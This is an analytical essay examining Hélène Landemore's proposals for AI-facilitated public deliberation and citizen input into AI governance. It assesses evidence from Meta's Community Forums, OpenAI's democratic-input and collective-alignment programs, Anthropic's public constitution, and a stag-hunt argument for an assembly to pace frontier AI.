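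A comparison of this kind shows only which summaries a group of raters found more accurate for a particular set of transcripts, so AI might not do as well in another language or with thousands of speakers. Raters may also miss what a summary leaves out. They can check a doubtful sentence against the transcript, but they have to know the whole discussion well to notice a missing argument.

Omissions matter most for people with unusual views. The Habermas Machine offers some encouraging evidence. Tessler and colleagues report that its first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and that the versions revised after critiques gave minorities more than their share. But a minority in a group of five is only one or two people, and the system had just received an opinion from each of them. It could much more easily leave out the view of one dissenter among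 1,000. The researchers measured influence by turning the texts into numbers and comparing them. They call this measure imperfect because a good compromise may use ideas that appeared in nobody's original opinion.

An AI critic could help people check summaries. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people found more flaws in summaries when an AI pointed out possible problems. Participants in a discussion can also check the summaries themselves, as they did at vTaiwan.

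### The French convention's question-answering tool

A summary of a public discussion can only include what someone recorded. The French citizens' convention on the end of life brought together about 185 randomly selected people for nine meetings. The civic technology company Make.org later released Panoramic, an AI tool that answers the public's questions about the convention. It searches the convention's material for relevant passages, picks 30 to 50, and has an LLM write an answer from them.

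In a joint interview with Democracy Technologies, Landemore told David Mas of Make.org that the tool was "mostly regurgitating what the experts said". It drew on the final report and films of the plenary sessions. The citizens had done much of their talking in small working groups, which she believed nobody had recorded, so the tool missed much of the convention's deliberation.

Mas replied that people in working groups usually don't want to be quoted, and suggested recording the groups and publishing anonymous AI summaries. Landemore asked why he couldn't publish the raw exchanges without names. Mas said that people address each other by name, and that a person's way of speaking can identify them. Both have a point, but keeping the transcripts private would make errors harder to detect, because outsiders couldn't check the summaries against them. Mas had already acknowledged that the tool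 sometimes missed things. Researchers at two French institutions, the CNRS and Sciences Po, were studying whether its summaries were biased or included invented material.

Landemore still valued the tool because it let outsiders check which experts had spoken and what they had said. She thought it could become more useful if France paired citizens' assemblies with referendums, since millions of voters would then want information they could trust. She didn't regard it as a tool for mass deliberation.

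### Can people deliberate across languages?

Landemore calls instant translation in multilingual groups "the next frontier". Meta's users didn't need it for the discussion in 19 languages that she cites, though her example may suggest that they talked across languages. Gelauff and colleagues explain that each room on the Stanford platform uses one language, so people in different rooms discussed the same questions, but only with others who spoke their language. The Finnish trial also had separate Finnish and Swedish groups, and its experts spoke in Finnish.

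The Conference on the Future of Europe went further, but it used machine translation for written contributions, where readers can reread a confusing sentence. In a live conversation, a translation mistake may change the subject before anyone notices it.

Human interpretation has problems too. At the Global Assembly, a 2021 citizens' assembly on the climate crisis with members from around the world, speakers had to pause for interpreters, who lacked time to convey nuance and personal stories. Some members also got better translations than others. Machine translation could save time and money, but it has tended to work best in languages with plenty of digital text for training. An assembly that relied on it might best serve English speakers, who already have an advantage.

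In her 2022 working paper, Landemore also warned that accurate translation may not be enough. Some interpreters in multilingual meetings also step in on behalf of people whom the others are ignoring, which researchers call political translation. An interpreter might explain why a migrant's remark matters, or ask the chair to let her finish. Landemore didn't expect AI to do this well. Political translation would also be hard to reconcile with the Stanford developers' aim of keeping their software neutral, and someone would have to decide whom the software should help and when.

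### Do people want AI in this role?

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025). Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in a public discussion, such as summarising arguments or detecting disruption. The researchers randomly assigned three of the tasks to AI and three to humans, then asked respondents how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the process to be.

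Respondents were less interested when AI did the task and expected lower quality, but the differences were small (about 0.15 standard deviations for interest and 0.22 for quality). They particularly disliked AI for summarising, structuring and combining arguments, which are among the jobs Landemore recommends it for. For checking facts, they were about as happy with AI as with humans.

This seems to conflict with the Habermas Machine experiment, in which people preferred the AI's work. But those participants had already agreed to take part and could read what the AI wrote, whereas the Germans had to imagine it. Many people might come to like AI facilitation once they tried it, but an organiser still has to persuade people who haven't tried it to accept the invitation.

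The reluctance largely disappeared among people who saw great benefits and few risks in AI, and grew among those who saw great risks and few benefits. These results support Landemore's concern about excluding people who are sceptical of technology. The problem would be worst in consultations on how to govern AI, which she most wants to see, because the people most worried about AI would be most likely to stay away.

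## Have AI-assisted consultations given the public a say over AI itself?

Landemore predicts that governments will enforce AI rules better in democracies that use AI to consult their citizens, but she offers no evidence for this, and little could exist yet. Researchers would have to compare how well similar AI laws are enforced in countries that had and had not consulted their people on a large scale. Even Taiwan has not held a consultation of that size about AI. The Loop's *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation* mentions Taiwanese citizen forums on AI governance that used Stanford's platform, but the national deliberations it describes had hundreds of participants, not millions. Enforcement also depends on inspectors, fines and courts, and Landemore doesn't explain how a consultation would strengthen them.

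The weaker claim that these consultations give the public some influence over AI is easier to test. Most of the evidence comes from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have all asked members of the public about their products.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta began experimenting with Community Forums in 2022. It already had an Oversight Board of lawyers and experts to rule on disputed content. Landemore writes in F&D that randomly selected users from several countries first discussed how Meta should handle content about the climate. In December 2022, about 6,000 users from 32 countries spent several days discussing bullying in the metaverse, Meta's virtual-reality platform. They spoke 19 languages and met in groups of 8 to 12, and Stanford's automated moderator ran the discussions. Landemore later heard that many had asked for each other's email addresses to stay in touch.

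What Meta did with their views is much less clear. Landemore told Democracy Technologies that the companies were "completely intransparent about the outcomes". She was relatively close to the people who ran the forums but didn't know what the outcomes "really were" or what would happen to the recommendations. A deliberative poll ends with a survey, so the organisers must know what participants thought. To judge whether the forum gave users a say, outsiders would also need to know which of Meta's rules changed because of it.

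Meta held two more forums in 2023 and 2024, this time on generative AI. The topics included how open chatbots should be with users, how they should handle cultural sensitivities, and how long companies should keep data. Landemore told Democracy Technologies that one of these forums had only 1,500 participants and cost a third as much as the 2022 forum. She feared that Meta would stop holding forums altogether if it saw no profit in them.

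Her figures imply that Meta spent about a third more on each participant, so they don't quite show a loss of interest. A smaller forum can also represent users nearly as well. In a simple random sample, cutting the sample from 6,000 people to 1,500 raises the margin of error from about 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points. But if the goal is mass participation, Meta moved further from it. Its AI assistant now has about a billion monthly users, so a forum of 1,500 would include about one in every 670,000.

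### OpenAI's grants and what followed

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratically deciding what rules AI systems should follow. The company's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate and then decide on an outcome in a transparent way. Each team had about 14 weeks to build a prototype and try it on at least 500 people.

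Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries competed for the grants. Landemore disclosed in her essay that she sat on the academic board that helped write the call and choose the winners. She calls the winners "the 10 most promising teams in the world", so she is partly praising her own committee's judgement. OpenAI was more modest in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), saying that far more than ten teams had qualified and that the committee had looked for a range of backgrounds and approaches.

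One team made a chatbot that took people through difficult scenarios and turned their answers into "value cards" for them to review. Another gave people tokens to spread across statements, so they could show how strongly they agreed or disagreed. A third used mathematics to pick a few statements that would represent the range of opinion in a group.

The Collective Dialogues team looked for rules that political opponents could accept. Every guideline it produced with American participants had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on vaccine information. But each session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them.

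Other results point to problems with holding a single large consultation. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so the result could depend on the date. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how AI models behaved.

OpenAI limited the grants to questions about model behaviour, such as when an assistant should give medical advice, because it could change a model to follow a recommendation and compare the two versions. It acknowledged that the public might also decide how to share out AI's benefits, but left that question for another time. That question is close to Landemore's main example of one that needs citizens' voices.

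The political scientist Henry Farrell writes in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* that AI companies ask the public about matters the companies find a nuisance, such as how to present disputed views, and avoid those central to their profits, such as who decides when to release a new model. OpenAI had acknowledged that the results of its program would not bind it "at least for now", and that the program was no substitute for government regulation.

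In January 2024, OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its systems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people by early 2025. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the first full attempt. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English, ranked four possible responses to each of up to 20 chatbot requests and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. The rankings differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

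The 80% figure may overstate how much people agree with OpenAI's Spec. As the company points out, earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how its model read the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the document. OpenAI also chose the requests and generated the responses.

After this consultation, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. But OpenAI staff made those decisions, and nobody asked the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant. The participants also never spoke to one another. By the definition in OpenAI's own 2023 call, this was a survey and not a democratic process. The company admitted that bigger changes would need more deliberation.

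In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI released more of what the same participants had written. *CoVal* contains about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 requests, and participants rated each criterion from −10 to 10. The full dataset includes criteria that conflict, while a shorter version keeps up to four compatible ones per request. For a request about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, one criterion was that the answer should be clear and one-sided. In the shorter version, the answer should instead give thorough pros and cons. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in the group. In a follow-up study, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

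The dataset lets outsiders see what participants wanted and check how far OpenAI's models fall short of it, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to do anything about the gap. OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that public feedback had led to many changes, but that staff from across the company approve the final text.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic went further in 2023 by training a language model on principles that members of the public had helped write. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to shape technology. About 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose principles and vote on them, and the researchers turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language for the model to follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) explains that this kind of training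 suits public input because the desired behaviour is written down where people can read it.

Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the resulting model was less biased in some areas than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. She concludes that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. The experiment is good evidence that a company can use ordinary people's statements to train a working model. It is weaker evidence that the public had control, because the researchers still decided how to turn the participants' votes and statements into a coherent document. A less biased model also doesn't necessarily do what the participants wanted.

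Landemore tells Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that his researchers have proved this approach can scale. She points to an AI interviewer that questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week in 2025. Those users described how they used AI and what they hoped for from it, but they didn't write any rules. Anthropic has let 1,000 people in one country shape a model's principles, but it hasn't yet given a global group this large the same role. When it published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, Landemore complained that a small internal team had written it with help from the model and a few outside experts.

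### How Landemore's proposals changed

Landemore's first plan for AI gave the companies a smaller role. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (June 2023), Landemore, Sorota and Tang called for a global citizens' assembly on AI. Andrew Sorota was a researcher at the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Futures, and Tang was still a minister in Taiwan. The global assembly would agree on the limits of AI and draw up a universal bill of rights, while local assemblies would work out policies for their own countries. The UN would commission the process because it had the best claim to legitimacy worldwide. AI leaders would help design and run it, alongside experts in participation and former members of citizens' assemblies.

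Six months later, in the F&D essay, she described Meta's forums and OpenAI's grants as promising steps in the same direction. She hoped that the grant-funded tools would soon be used in a global deliberation on AI, "in line with the vision" of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Landemore is much harsher in her interview with Democracy Technologies. The interview is undated but probably came after the essay, because she mentions Meta's smaller forum and speaks of her work for OpenAI in the past tense. She believed many of the people running these programs were sincere, but she called the companies' incentives "completely misaligned with the common good" and said Meta's forums sounded "more and more like a big PR push". She proposed public funding, because a platform for deliberation across cultures is a public good that no company can expect to make much money from.

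In August 2026, she nevertheless asked the same companies to start a global consultation. She would still prefer several years of in-person assemblies, but thought AI might advance too fast for that. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each had roughly a billion monthly users, and no government could reach as many people so quickly.

Her plan has three tiers:

| Tier | Who takes part | What it produces |
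|---|---|---|
| LLM consultation | Users of the main chatbots, answering an AI's questions | A draft global constitution for AI within months |
| Online deliberation | People talking to one another, with AI facilitators | A fuller text that corrects the draft |
| Citizens' assemblies | Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, then a global assembly | A text that confirms, amends or replaces the earlier ones |

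Only the second and third tiers involve deliberation as Landemore defines it. The first tier resembles Martin Hilbert's AI-written policy platform, which she rejected in 2022, except that she now treats the AI's text as a starting point for human argument. If time ran out after the first tier, the only result would be the kind of document she used to say could not make a law legitimate.

Landemore admits that the people who answered might not be representative, but replies that the men who wrote most early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. The comparison does not help her plan, which she justifies by the shortage of time, because the US Constitution took effect in 1789 and did not guarantee women the vote until 1920. A consultation through chatbots would also leave out people who avoid AI. If chatbot users tend to share the optimism that OpenAI's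 teams found among online recruits, the first draft would probably ask for fewer limits on AI than the world's population wants.

Landemore also accepts that the AI models would bring their own values to the task. She cites *The Economist*, which compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or more individualist than any society. She suggests reporting results by region to keep real disagreements visible, and having several companies' models debate the draft to record the reasoning. But she concedes that a few companies would still control all the models.

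### What could an assembly decide?

Some questions about AI may suit ordinary citizens much better than others. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026), a blog post sympathetic to assemblies, separates four jobs. It argues that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted properly. They are badly suited to finding out why an AI system failed, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. In an emergency, officials have to act quickly, but an assembly could set limits on their powers in advance.

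Most of Landemore's plan holds up under this test. Her August questions are about what people want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. She developed the case in October 2026 on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast, where she and the host discussed why officials, technical experts and companies should not settle AI's purpose and limits on their own (Landemore, 2026).

Her next proposal comes closer to technical questions. In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow the pace at which their models improve, and Altman agreed. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that the companies, and the American and Chinese governments behind them, still can't slow down because none of them trusts the others to do the same. They compare this to a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay, but any of them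 can leave and catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and leaves only for fear that someone else will.

An example with invented numbers shows why trust matters. Suppose a company assigns a value of 4 to a slowdown that everyone joins, 3 to racing whatever the others do, and 0 to slowing down while a rival races. It should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that everyone else will. If it has six rivals and is 95% sure that each will slow down, the chance that all six will is only about 74%, so it races. If inspections made it 99% sure of each rival, that chance would rise to 94%, and it would slow down.

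Landemore and Tang therefore want independent checks and a witness that all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators examine their systems, but a rival has little reason to trust evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own risk limits. The essay proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments. The assembly might use Xiyue's division of labour, in which experts measure the risks and citizens decide how much is acceptable. But it would need members from both China and the United States, and each government would have to believe that the other had not chosen or pressured them.

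The argument also depends on everyone preferring the shared slowdown. If a government valued winning the race at 5, it would do better to race even if it were certain its rivals would slow down, and no witness could change that. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes a US Federal Trade Commission official as saying, "We need to win this SI [superintelligence] race absolutely". Austin also reports that President Trump had threatened AI companies with prosecution and regulation if they tried to slow development.

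### Would anyone have to listen?

Landemore doesn't expect her global constitution to have the force of law. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but campaigners and governments have cited for decades. States and companies that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to preferential supplies of chips, but other governments and companies would have to impose those penalties voluntarily. She acknowledges that many countries that signed the Declaration violate it every day, but argues that a weak norm is better than none.

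Recent American policy suggests that the main problem is not a lack of information about what the public wants. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI even if these slowed its development. At the end of September 2026, AI company leaders instead signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up their own standards body with no public regulator above it. Landemore could reply that an assembly's considered judgement would be harder to dismiss than the first reactions recorded in a poll, but the French government's treatment of the Great National Debate gives little reason to think so.

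This is why she wants governments to promise action in advance and the UN to convene the final assembly. The UN now has a forum that could host one. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reports that the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. In July 2026, Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly, published recommendations for bringing citizens' deliberation into the next Dialogue. Campaigners were still asking for what the *Fortune* article had proposed more than three years earlier.

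Farrell and his co-author, the political scientist Hahrie Han, think it is a mistake to focus on assemblies. Farrell argues that a randomly selected group gives information about what the public might think, but nobody has authorised its members to decide anything or can hold them to account, and they go home when the meeting ends. This suits engineers, who are used to building small models of large things, and executives, who can ignore an inconvenient result. If Meta turned its forums into a standing institution, as Landemore has called for, they would last longer, but their members would still have no constituency.

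Farrell and Han would rather study how AI affects lasting groups such as parties, unions and social movements, whose members share interests and can keep up pressure after a decision. One of their examples is the dispute over the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donors' families forced their way in, and the groups eventually reached a compromise that most could accept. Patients and families had a say over the algorithm because they had a stake in it and persisted. This took a decade, however, and Landemore turned to the AI companies because she fears there may not be that much time.
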